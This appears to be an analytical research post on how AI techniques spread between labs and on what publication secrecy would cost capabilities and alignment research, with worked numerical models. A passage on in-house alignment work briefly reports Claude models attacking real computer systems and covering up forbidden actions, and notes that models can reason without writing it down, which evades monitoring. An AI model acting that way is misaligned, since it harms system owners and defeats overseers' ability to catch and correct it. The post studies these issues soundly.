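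Moonshot had shown that Muon could work on a very large model. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports adding a technique to prevent unstable training, then pretraining a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. DeepSeek left that technique out because its own attention design already prevented the instability.

Luck helped make this work, as the blog post alone was not enough. According to *Dion3* (2026), the software Moonshot used happened to divide data between chips in a way that suited Muon, but newer versions no longer do. Moonshot's design also kept most of its matrices small, so Muon took little compute to run. A company with a different design or newer software would have to redo some of the engineering.

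### Spreading without a paper

An idea can spread even if its inventor publishes nothing. Competitors can at least learn that something is possible, which helps them decide where to direct their effort. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile and gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind demonstrated it in late 2020 but disclosed only the outline of its design. Seven months later, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. The academics had worked from the outline, since the detailed papers on both systems came out on the same day. They had also used about half the compute, so we can't tell how much of the gap in accuracy came from the missing details.

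Researchers can rediscover an idea independently even without a demonstration. Those at different companies often try the same things because they read the same literature and run into the same bottlenecks. For example, some people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. Such cases are hard to count because outsiders can seldom tell whether an idea was rediscovered or spread through gossip.

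Staff who change employers take ideas with them, along with practical skill that no paper contains. In 2019 Philippe Tillet and two Harvard colleagues published Triton, a language for writing fast programs for AI chips. OpenAI hired Tillet and used Triton to train gpt-oss, whose model card cites the paper and lists him as a contributor. Epoch AI notes that researchers also move from rich companies to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, but rich companies pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Nobody has measured how much capability spreads this way.

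Released weights spread designs, sometimes back and forth between competitors. OpenAI used attention sinks, which others had published in 2023, in gpt-oss. The DeepSeek-V4 report credits both the 2023 paper and OpenAI's release for the technique. DeepSeek had had access to the paper for more than two years, so the release may have mattered as evidence that the technique was worth using in a serious model. Releases do not spread data recipes in the same way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full data recipe.

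Finally, a company can train on a rival's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of this, as well as MiniMax, and Fast Company Middle East reports that Google similarly complained that one actor had prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's alleged exchanges with Claude would give about 100 billion tokens, at perhaps 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to teach its R1 model's reasoning to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

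R1 scores 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Of those smaller models trained on R1's outputs, the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that copying outputs reduces the compute a developer needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. Copying transfers skills more than ideas, because the copier sees good answers without seeing how the rival's model learned to produce them. To go much further, the copier would still need to do its own reinforcement learning.

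### The transformer, from Google to GPT

Google researchers posted the transformer paper in June 2017. It was about translation, and it described the design in enough detail for others to rebuild it. OpenAI described its first GPT model in June 2018.

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI kept only the half of the transformer that generates text. Other Google researchers had already published a model of that kind, which wrote Wikipedia articles. OpenAI trained its version, GPT, to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it further on tasks such as answering questions. Earlier papers, including one from Google in 2015, had also described pretraining a model on plain text before training it on a task. The main ideas were therefore public, and OpenAI's contribution was to combine them and later scale up the result. OpenAI published its work too, and in October 2018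 Google released BERT, which adopted the same two stages. The BERT paper compared the model directly with GPT.

If Google had kept the transformer secret, competitors might have noticed that its translations were getting better. They would have learned very little from that about why, and nothing about uses of the design that Google had not yet tried.

### Reasoning, from o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. It said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training tasks or the way it scored answers. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, which made the reasoning hard to copy.

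Competitors had some hints. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points to an OpenAI paper on rewarding individual reasoning steps and to the company's hiring of the researcher Noam Brown. It also says that by mid-2024 every major developer was publishing research on giving models more time to think.

DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1 with its weights and a paper explaining the method. The training program gives the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and collects a group of attempts at each one. Simple rules give each attempt a reward r. GRPO then calculates

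advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, which is why developers need tasks that are difficult but possible.

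DeepSeek had already published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. GRPO needs less compute than the algorithm it is based on, which OpenAI had published in 2017. An important part of DeepSeek's answer to o1 was therefore public before o1 itself. The release of o1 added evidence that reinforcement learning on this scale would be worthwhile. The public hints were also partly misleading. DeepSeek reports that it tried rewarding individual steps, as OpenAI's earlier paper might have suggested, and got better results without it.

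How long DeepSeek took to match o1-preview depends on the test. On Epoch AI's index, R1, released 130 days after o1-preview, scored 139.7 to o1-preview's 135.8, though the error ranges overlap. R1 scored below the full version of o1, which came out in December 2024 and scored 142.7. Cloutier and colleagues used a different set of tests and found that DeepSeek took 8.5 months, until the end of May 2025, to match o1-preview.

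Other companies were already developing reasoning models when DeepSeek published its explanation. Google released a new version of its own the day after R1, too soon to have learned from the paper, and Anthropic followed in February. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If the rumour and nostalgebraist's account are both right, Anthropic knew how to train a reasoning model in autumn 2024 but took about another year to do it on a large scale.

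Surprisingly, the transformer, a published idea, took a year to reach a competitor's model, while the unpublished method behind o1 took four months. This is partly because the field had far more researchers and chips by 2024. Also, o1 demonstrated a result that every competitor immediately wanted, whereas nobody yet knew the best use for the method in the transformer paper when it came out.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that "Nothing stays secret forever". But cases like o1 are a biased sample of secrets, since outsiders can study only those that got out. If OpenAI or Google has an idea that no competitor has found in three years, no study of how ideas spread would include it.

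### How far behind open-weight models are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models available to the public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach Kimi's score on an index that covers models from different years. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it widens by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

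Most other measurements give a longer gap. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. For hacking skills, Barry estimates six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found four to seven. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, so the private figure is probably closer to what a user with unusual problems would notice.

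It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Cloutier and colleagues find that the time open models need to match the first closed model of each "era" has halved each time, but there have been only three eras. In the latest era, open models took 4.8 months in one comparison and 6 in the other, and only the first is close to half of the previous era's 8.5 months. AISI's figure has fallen from an earlier range of six to ten months, while Epoch AI's average has risen from about three months in its October 2025 analysis, which its *Open-weight models* lists alongside later analyses.

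All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time the followers will need to reach today's best score. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its index. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so a follower improving at that pace would need nearly seven months to gain 8 points.

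The measurements also start from public releases, and companies have stronger models before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that at most about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Adding a delay of that length would extend Raschka's 64-day gap to about 178 days. Moonshot also has delays before release, so the gap between the companies' internal models could be anywhere between those two figures.

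### Why a short gap fits both views

The capability gap between leaders and followers should be short if ideas spread easily, because competitors would pick up each advance within months. It can also be short if compute matters most, provided the followers' compute grows as fast as the leaders'. Epoch AI guesses that the capability gap has stayed roughly constant because the compute gap has.

If effective compute at the frontier grows 50× a year, 5× from training compute and 10× from software, as Ho's best guess implies, then the leader has 50^(1/3), or about 3.7, times as much effective compute as a follower four months behind. Very different companies could be in that follower's position.

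| Follower's training compute | Follower's software |
|---|---|
| 3.7× less than the leader's | As efficient as the leader's |
| The same as the leader's | 3.7× less efficient, or about 7 months behind |
| 10× less than the leader's | 2.7× more efficient |

Three followers are the same number of months behind the leader, but their situations differ. The first has all the leader's ideas but too few chips, the second has enough chips but lacks the ideas, and the third may have made up for its lack of chips by copying the leader's outputs.

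If the followers depend on new ideas reaching them, a short gap means those ideas must spread quickly. A training run takes perhaps three months, so a company that learned a new pretraining technique on the day of a rival's release would need at least that long to produce a model that used it. Raschka's gap leaves almost no extra time to find out how the technique works. Either the followers learn about new techniques before the release, or they get most of their improvement elsewhere, including from post-training, which they can change faster.

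Moonshot's own progress seems to combine more compute with better software. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, from a year earlier. K3 also uses 104 billion parameters for each token, up from 32 billion. If Moonshot trained both models on the same number of tokens, compute rose 3.25-fold, and software supplied about 44 percent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. On its Kimi website, Moonshot presents K3 as the latest step in a "sustained push at the scaling frontier".

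Better data on training compute would help separate the two views. If a follower matches a leader's old score with about the compute the leader used, it may have caught up just by buying enough compute. If it needs much less, it has acquired better software or copied the leader's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and, far more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as much. General software progress of 10× a year would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 2 in four months. So either DeepSeek had unusually efficient methods or help from other models, or the estimate for o1 is too high.

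Owning plenty of chips does not guarantee a leading model. Meta is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, but its closed model Muse Spark scored 152.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, a level Google had passed 141 days earlier. Open-weight developers are about as far behind. Amazon's position in Raschka's comparison also suggests this, although neither company's score shows how much of its compute went into the model.

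The most informative evidence would come from a change in one factor while the other stayed the same. American companies are building data centres faster than their Chinese competitors, which export controls prevent from buying the best chips. If Chinese models fall more months behind as the gap in compute widens, while papers and weights circulate as before, compute is probably the main cause. If leaders instead stopped publishing and withheld their strongest models from the public, and followers fell further behind even though their share of the world's chips had not changed, the followers' earlier progress must have depended on what the leaders released.

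## What secrecy would cost capabilities and alignment research

If the leading companies stopped publishing, the damage to each field would depend on how much of its progress comes from papers and how much of what those papers contain would spread anyway. Nobody has measured either quantity, but a simple model gives the loss for a range of values.

### A model of the loss

Suppose a field's yearly progress is the sum of three parts:

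progress = compute growth + in-house work + published ideas

For capabilities, we can measure each part in orders of magnitude of effective compute, because the underlying gains multiply and their logarithms add. Let s be the share of progress that comes from published ideas, and λ the fraction of those ideas that would still reach developers through leaks or rediscovery. Secrecy then cuts the growth rate by

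loss = s × (1 − λ).

One value for s, 18 percent, comes from Mertens and colleagues' comparison of frontier models, where shared progress supplied 0.7 of the 3.9 log-odds points that raised scores. The table also includes values of 30 and 60 percent and assumes that half of the ideas leak. All three rows are illustrations, not estimates. The last column starts from the 50-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Ho's best guess implies.

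| Share from published ideas | Growth lost to secrecy | Time to make a year's progress | Yearly growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 9% | 13.2 months | 35× |
| 30% | 15% | 14.1 months | 28× |
| 60% | 30% | 17.1 months | 15× |

The 60 percent in the last row is close to the maximum. Ho's best guess is that all software progress supplies 59 percent of growth, so published ideas could reach 60 percent only if nearly every software gain came from a paper, or if ideas also got credit for the compute they made worth buying. In the middle row, about half of software progress comes from papers.

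Papers could account for less than 18 percent, because shared progress also includes things like base models that anyone can download. Shared progress would rise to 23 percent of the total (0.7 of 3.0 points) with the lower compute estimate for GPT-4.5, and to 25 percent (0.8 of 3.2 points) with the coefficients for large models.

Leakage matters as much as the share. The three losses would be 18, 30 and 60 percent if nothing leaked, but about 4, 6 and 12 percent if four fifths leaked. Competitors copied o1 quickly, which suggests that λ is high for ideas whose results customers can see. A better way to filter training data could stay hidden for much longer, since nobody outside the company would know to look for it.

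### Ideas that arrive late

Secrecy may delay an idea rather than remove it, because other developers can rediscover it in time. If every published idea reached developers d years late and nothing else changed, ideas would arrive at the old rate again after the first d years, but the field would stay s × d years behind where it would have been. With a one-year delay, the permanent lag is 2.2, 3.6 or 7.2 months under the three settings.

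A fixed delay is much less serious than slower growth. In the middle setting, a 15 percent loss of growth puts the field nine months behind after five years and eighteen months behind after ten, while a one-year delay leaves it 3.6 months behind at both points. The two are hard to tell apart at first, because growth would fall by 30 percent in the first year of the delay, and an observer could easily mistake this for lasting damage.

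The lag stays fixed only if researchers make their discoveries on the same dates as before, but they often need one another's results first. OpenAI built GPT on Google's transformer, and Google then used GPT's two training stages for BERT. Suppose each step in such a chain takes a year of work, and secrecy adds four months before the next group learns of it. The steps then come every sixteen months instead of twelve, so this part of progress permanently slows by a quarter. If published ideas supply 30 percent of all progress, the total slows by 7.5 percent.

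### An idea that gains value every year

The model also gives every idea a fixed value, which is badly wrong for a scale-dependent innovation. An idea like the transformer might give a 6× gain when a company first uses it, and the gain might then grow in proportion to training compute raised to the power of 0.42. If training compute grows 5× a year, the gain roughly doubles each year. A company that never learned of the idea would be 6× behind at the start and about 180× behind five years later.

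That doubling amounts to 0.29 orders of magnitude a year, or 17 percent of the 1.7 that Ho's best guess implies. Hiding this one idea would slow a competitor's growth about as much as hiding every published idea in the 18 percent setting with no leaks, in addition to the initial sixfold loss. The regression behind the 18 percent would leave out most of this loss, because it counts the gains from a steeper scaling curve as gains from compute.

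Competitors with plenty of compute might well rediscover such an idea, so the harm from secrecy is likely to be very uneven. It could be small for years and then very large if a company hid an idea as important as the transformer and nobody else found it for a long time. An average such as 9 percent would not describe either period accurately.

### One silent company or all of them

Everything so far assumes that the whole field stops publishing. Suppose instead that five companies each publish a fifth of the ideas, and take the middle setting. If one company stops, each of the other four loses a fifth of the 15 percent, or 3 percent. The company that stops loses nothing, because it can still read the others' papers. If all five stop, each keeps its own ideas but loses four fifths of the 15 percent, or 12 percent.

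A company that cares only about its own speed therefore gains nothing directly by publishing, whatever the others do, even though all five are slower when none of them publishes. A company can also stop publishing, see no slowdown, and wrongly conclude that papers never mattered.

Universities and small groups would presumably keep publishing. They supplied five of the nine outside ideas in gpt-oss, but the transformer and mixture-of-experts came from Google.

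The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction between one developer becoming more open and all of them doing so in 2017, when the large companies still published freely. He argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that a company that chooses to be more open than its commercial interests require would probably speed up the field, especially if it shares theory or general methods. He found it unclear whether a rule pushing everyone towards openness would do the same, because companies would earn less from their ideas and might spend less on research.

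Conversely, this suggests that general secrecy would slow capabilities research less than the table implies, since companies have more reason to fund ideas they can keep to themselves. But Bostrom also mentions two drawbacks of secrecy that the table omits, which are that companies duplicate one another's work and that talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He did not try to estimate the net effect, and researchers' preference for publishing may matter less to today's companies because they compete for staff with very high pay.

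### Why small groups lose more

The same formula applies to alignment research, with different values for the share (s) and the leakage rate (λ). The secrecy asymmetry holds whenever s × (1 − λ) is larger for alignment than for capabilities. If published ideas supply 60 percent of progress in alignment and 18 percent in capabilities, and half of those ideas leak in each field, secrecy reduces growth by 30 percent in alignment and 9 percent in capabilities.

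Leakage may well be lower in alignment research than in capabilities research. A product launch shows competitors that a new capability is possible, and they have strong commercial reasons to copy it. A better way to check whether a model is honest may never be visible to customers, and far fewer people are working on the problem who could rediscover it.

A footnote in Bostrom's paper contains a model that shows why size matters. Suppose a project needs k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. A group of n researchers working for y years then finds each idea with probability

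1 − e^(−r × n × y)

and finds all k with that probability raised to the power k. Bostrom used this to show that closed development favours large groups in a race to build advanced AI. It applies equally well to a scattered research field.

Suppose ten small alignment groups each have r × n × y = 0.5, and a solution needs five ideas. Each group has a 39 percent chance of finding any particular idea but only a 0.9 percent chance of finding all five. The chance that at least one group succeeds is 9 percent if they work in isolation and 97 percent if they share everything. A single company with ten times as many capabilities researchers as one of these groups would have the same 97 percent chance of solving an equally difficult capabilities problem without reading anyone else's papers.

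Here the asymmetry comes entirely from the size of the groups, so it would exist even if alignment were the same kind of work as capabilities. But it depends on success requiring several ideas. If one idea were enough, there would be a 99 percent chance that at least one of ten isolated groups found it, the same as if they had shared their work. Bostrom calls his model too simple to be realistic, and real groups are never completely isolated, so the gap between 9 and 97 percent is an extreme case.

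*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of pooled effort. It surveys the unsolved problems in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal machinery produces its outputs. Its writers worked at more than a dozen institutions, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, non-profit groups and several universities. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan support this kind of collaboration because they think alignment is hard enough to need many people who coordinate their work and combine different approaches, which is much more difficult if the work isn't public.

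### What outside critics add

Alignment researchers may also find it harder than capabilities researchers to tell when they are wrong. A capabilities team that changes a training method can check whether loss falls or benchmark scores rise. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model would still behave well if it believed that no one was watching. Bostrom argues that developers can therefore deceive themselves more easily about an AI system's safety than about its abilities, so outside criticism should help safety work more than capabilities work. He also expects outsiders to be more willing than companies to work on safety, because everyone shares the benefits.

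AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* applies this argument to the first company to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning here an AI system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task). The post predicts that the company will hide the system for some months, leaving a few dozen insiders to judge whether it is safe. It recommends giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models a company uses internally, and estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem.

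Adding people rarely speeds up research in proportion to their number. If alignment research responded to labour as capabilities research does in Greenblatt's formula, 10 to 1,000 times the labour would speed it up by about 3.5 to 45 times, but only if the newcomers were as skilled and well informed as the insiders. Even a 3.5-fold speedup would be a very large gain, and a single outsider who spots a fatal flaw in a safety argument could contribute far more than the average newcomer.

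Bostrom also gave a reason to expect the opposite asymmetry. He thought safety work would be fairly open in any case, so more openness across the board would mostly help capabilities. By the same reasoning, more secrecy across the board would mostly harm capabilities, as long as companies kept publishing their safety research.

Selective secrecy of this kind can reverse the result. Suppose companies hide 80 percent of the capability ideas they would otherwise publish but only 20 percent of the alignment ideas, and half of the hidden ideas leak. If published ideas account for 30 percent of growth in capabilities research and 60 percent in alignment research, capabilities research loses 12 percent of its growth. Alignment research loses only 6 percent, even though it depends twice as much on publication.

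Much of the evidence about safety is also evidence about capabilities, as METR found when it assessed Anthropic. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some of Anthropic's redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. Secrecy meant to hold back rivals therefore also kept outside researchers from checking a safety assessment.

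### Alignment research inside the companies

Since 2025, much alignment research has come to depend on the same things as capabilities research, including access to the newest models, large amounts of compute and knowledge of how a company trains its systems. This makes Premise 2, that alignment depends mostly on ideas, less plausible than it was when much of the research was theoretical.

The change is clearest in interpretability. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses practical problems where it has a comparative advantage and measures progress by experiment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

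Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what happens inside the company. The team investigates why Claude models have misbehaved, including cases where they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. It also wants to catch such behaviour during training. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable for this, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. The alternative is to inspect the model's internal activity, which requires access to its parameters, so outsiders can't do it with a closed model even if they have read every published paper.

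Compute is a further obstacle. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. At about that time, the company was spending almost $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure. Assuming, only for illustration, that 25 percent of this went to research and development, safety work was using about $150 million a quarter, which few university groups could come close to.

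Companies can also replace some outside help with automation. Anthropic used to rely partly on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways around its safeguards against misuse. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would match or exceed the combined findings of the programme's hundreds of participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal in October, ahead of its target date. Outsiders are easiest to replace in this kind of safety work, because an attempt to get past a safeguard either succeeds or fails. The result is little evidence that automation could replace them on the questions where Bostrom expected insiders to deceive themselves.

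If these developments have reduced the published share of alignment progress from 60 to 30 percent, secrecy about papers would reduce the field's growth by 15 percent, the same as for capabilities in the middle setting, and the asymmetry would disappear. Hiding the models themselves does more damage to a field that depends on access to them, so as alignment work moves in-house, openness about models matters more than openness about papers.

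Companies can also publish their in-house work. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during testing and internal use. Outsiders could not have gathered that evidence and have only the company's account of it. They would lose that source if Anthropic stopped publishing such reports, though its own researchers would lose little.

Open-weight models are a partial substitute for outsiders, who can inspect their internal activity freely. These models trail the best closed ones by several months on most measures, so research on them is rarely far out of date. But a problem that first appears in a new closed model, or that comes from one company's training method, may not exist in any model that outsiders can study.

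A company can also admit selected outsiders. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would preserve some independent criticism without publishing anything sensitive. It would not help researchers who have good ideas but are not invited, and the argument for open exchange is mainly about them.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

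Alignment researchers, like the companies, decide what to withhold, and they have argued for years about their own papers. Interpretability is the hardest case because understanding a model can also help people improve it. *the risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* makes this point and names Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among those who raised it earlier.

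In 2023 Soares supported interpretability research and guessed that the field was not close to discoveries that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if researchers learned enough to make a real difference to safety, they would find serious capability improvements first, and he thought they should keep their findings private from then on. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance the frontier. He accepted that this would slow the research, and thought it much more important to stop the open publication of direct capabilities work.

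A commenter replied that people underestimate how much secrecy would hurt interpretability research when they picture the field as a search for one big insight. The commenter thinks it is partly about building tools. Cars and programming libraries became good because thousands of people used them, complained about them and made small changes. If interpretability works like that, it needs a software package that everyone uses, and a closed group can't produce one.

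Both arguments are reasonable, and they differ largely over k in Bostrom's model. If one idea is enough, isolated groups can do almost as well as connected ones. If progress takes thousands of contributions, closing the field shuts out contributors as well as readers. For example, if each contribution makes a tool 1 percent better, two hundred make it about seven times better, while a closed team that makes only twenty improves it by 22 percent.

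The commenter thought open tools would probably help capabilities too, but preferred a world in which capabilities were six months further along after five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. That is a speed-up of about 10 percent, which is a lot to attribute to interpretability alone. In 2023 another participant could recall only two papers in which interpretability had led to better language models, both from the same laboratory. Lindsey's account suggests that the connection has since become closer, because a team that diagnoses problems during training is helping to produce the next model. It is unclear whether this also makes the model more capable.

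Hobbhahn and Chan recommend a compromise they call differential publishing. Researchers would first show a few trusted people any work that could greatly advance capabilities, and would publish the rest widely. This requires recognising which results are dangerous. Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests that this can be difficult, because an idea whose benefit grows with compute may look useless in a small experiment.

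Some people want much more secrecy than Soares does. One LessWrong post asked alignment researchers to stop publishing ideas about AI and to discuss them only in private with people they trust. It argued that almost any insight into AI can help capabilities, and that capabilities researchers have far more people and money to exploit it. It also argued that alignment needs more time for work in which each step builds on the last. It concluded that researchers should ask whether a paper helps alignment more than capabilities, not just whether it helps alignment at all.

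Several people disagreed, partly because they thought the call overestimated how much a stray idea could help capabilities research. The field already has more ideas than anyone can test, and capabilities researchers tend to ignore new ones that lack strong experimental results. They need to know which ideas work. One critic also argued that if capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers by ten to one and the two groups are equally able, every alignment researcher could switch to capabilities and add only 10 percent to its labour. By Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up capabilities research by about 5 percent. Publishing alignment papers should normally speed it up by less than that, whereas ending publication could slow alignment research by far more.

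The comparison generally holds, but it has at least one possible exception. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, came largely from researchers interested in alignment. It helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a very popular product. Some alignment researchers doubt that it sped up the field much, since companies had strong reasons to find something similar. If it did speed up the field much, one alignment idea contributed far more to capabilities than the number of people behind it would suggest.

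### Speed and the size of the lead

Bostrom expected modest changes in openness to have only a modest effect on the pace of AI. He worried more that openness brings competitors closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate them, and a leader might then be unable to pause.

Suppose, in his example, that a system needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A company with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a three-month lead has to give up its lead or skip the work. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the system slower. The cost model leaves this out because it counts only growth rates. Secrecy that slowed every company by 9 percent might still be worthwhile if it gave a careful leader a longer lead, but it might be harmful if the leader was careless.

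The post from AI Futures Project says its author once opposed openness because it would intensify competition, but now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces. The post adds that the Chinese government will probably find out anyway, much as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while most of the US Congress did not. This second argument is less persuasive for competition between American companies, which are presumably worse at spying than a state is.

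The post recommends partial openness, in which the public knows what the newest systems can do and scientists can study them, but the parameters stay out of reach of terrorists. Bostrom considered each kind of openness separately and reached a compatible conclusion. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and had serious doubts only about openness in science and source code. Both positions would protect a leader's technical advantage while letting outsiders do much of the work that alignment research needs from them.

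### Two decisions that depend on the same fact

The share of capability progress that comes from published ideas matters both to companies and governments deciding whether to withhold capability ideas to slow AI down, and to alignment researchers deciding whether to publish work that might also help capabilities. The higher the share, the more both kinds of paper help capabilities, though people often discuss the two decisions separately.

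Suppose alignment papers make up a tenth of the published ideas that help capabilities, which is probably an overestimate. If half of all ideas would leak even when withheld, publishing the alignment papers speeds up capabilities by about 0.9 percent in the 18 percent setting and 3 percent in the 60 percent setting. Withholding every published idea would slow capabilities by 9 percent in the first setting and 30 percent in the second.

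The following numbers are invented to illustrate the choices. With full publication, capabilities research will reach a dangerous level in five years, and alignment research will be ready for it in six. Published ideas supply 60 percent of alignment progress, and half of them leak.

| What researchers withhold | Capabilities, 18% setting | Capabilities, 60% setting | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
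| Nothing | 5.0 years | 5.0 years | 6.0 years |
| Alignment papers only | 5.0 years | 5.2 years | 8.6 years |
| Capability papers only | 5.4 years | 6.8 years | 6.0 years |
| Both | 5.5 years | 7.1 years | 8.6 years |

If compute dominates, as in the 18 percent setting, withholding capability ideas delays capabilities by about five months, which isn't enough. Publishing alignment work speeds up capabilities by less than a month over the five years. Alignment researchers would be making a serious mistake in this case if they stopped publishing, because it would delay their own field by more than two and a half years.

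If ideas dominate, withholding capability papers is an effective way to slow capability progress, and it is the only policy in the table that lets alignment finish first. General secrecy now slows both fields equally, by 30 percent. Publishing dual-use alignment work is riskier than before and brings the dangerous date forward by about two months. On these numbers, withholding all of it would still do more harm than good, but a researcher with one unusually powerful result would have a much better reason to keep it private.

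The row for capability papers makes that policy look better than it is, for two reasons. It is based on the assumption that alignment researchers lose nothing when companies hide how they train their models, although outsiders already complain about how little they know. It also applies only if every company takes part. If only one of five companies withheld its ideas in the 60 percent setting, the other four would slow by about 6 percent and reach the dangerous level in 5.3 years, and the company withholding its ideas would not slow down at all. A single company therefore can't justify its secrecy by saying it would slow the field meaningfully, though it may have other good reasons for it.

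Some common views about secrecy are hard to defend together. If secrecy barely slows capabilities because progress comes mostly from compute, ordinary alignment papers shouldn't speed up capabilities much either. Someone who wants alignment researchers to stay silent because ideas are so powerful should accept that secrecy about capabilities would slow AI considerably, and should be less confident that such secrecy would mainly hurt alignment research. The exception is a rare idea whose benefit grows with compute. A person could consistently think that most papers hardly matter and still want researchers to withhold that idea, if they could recognise it in time.
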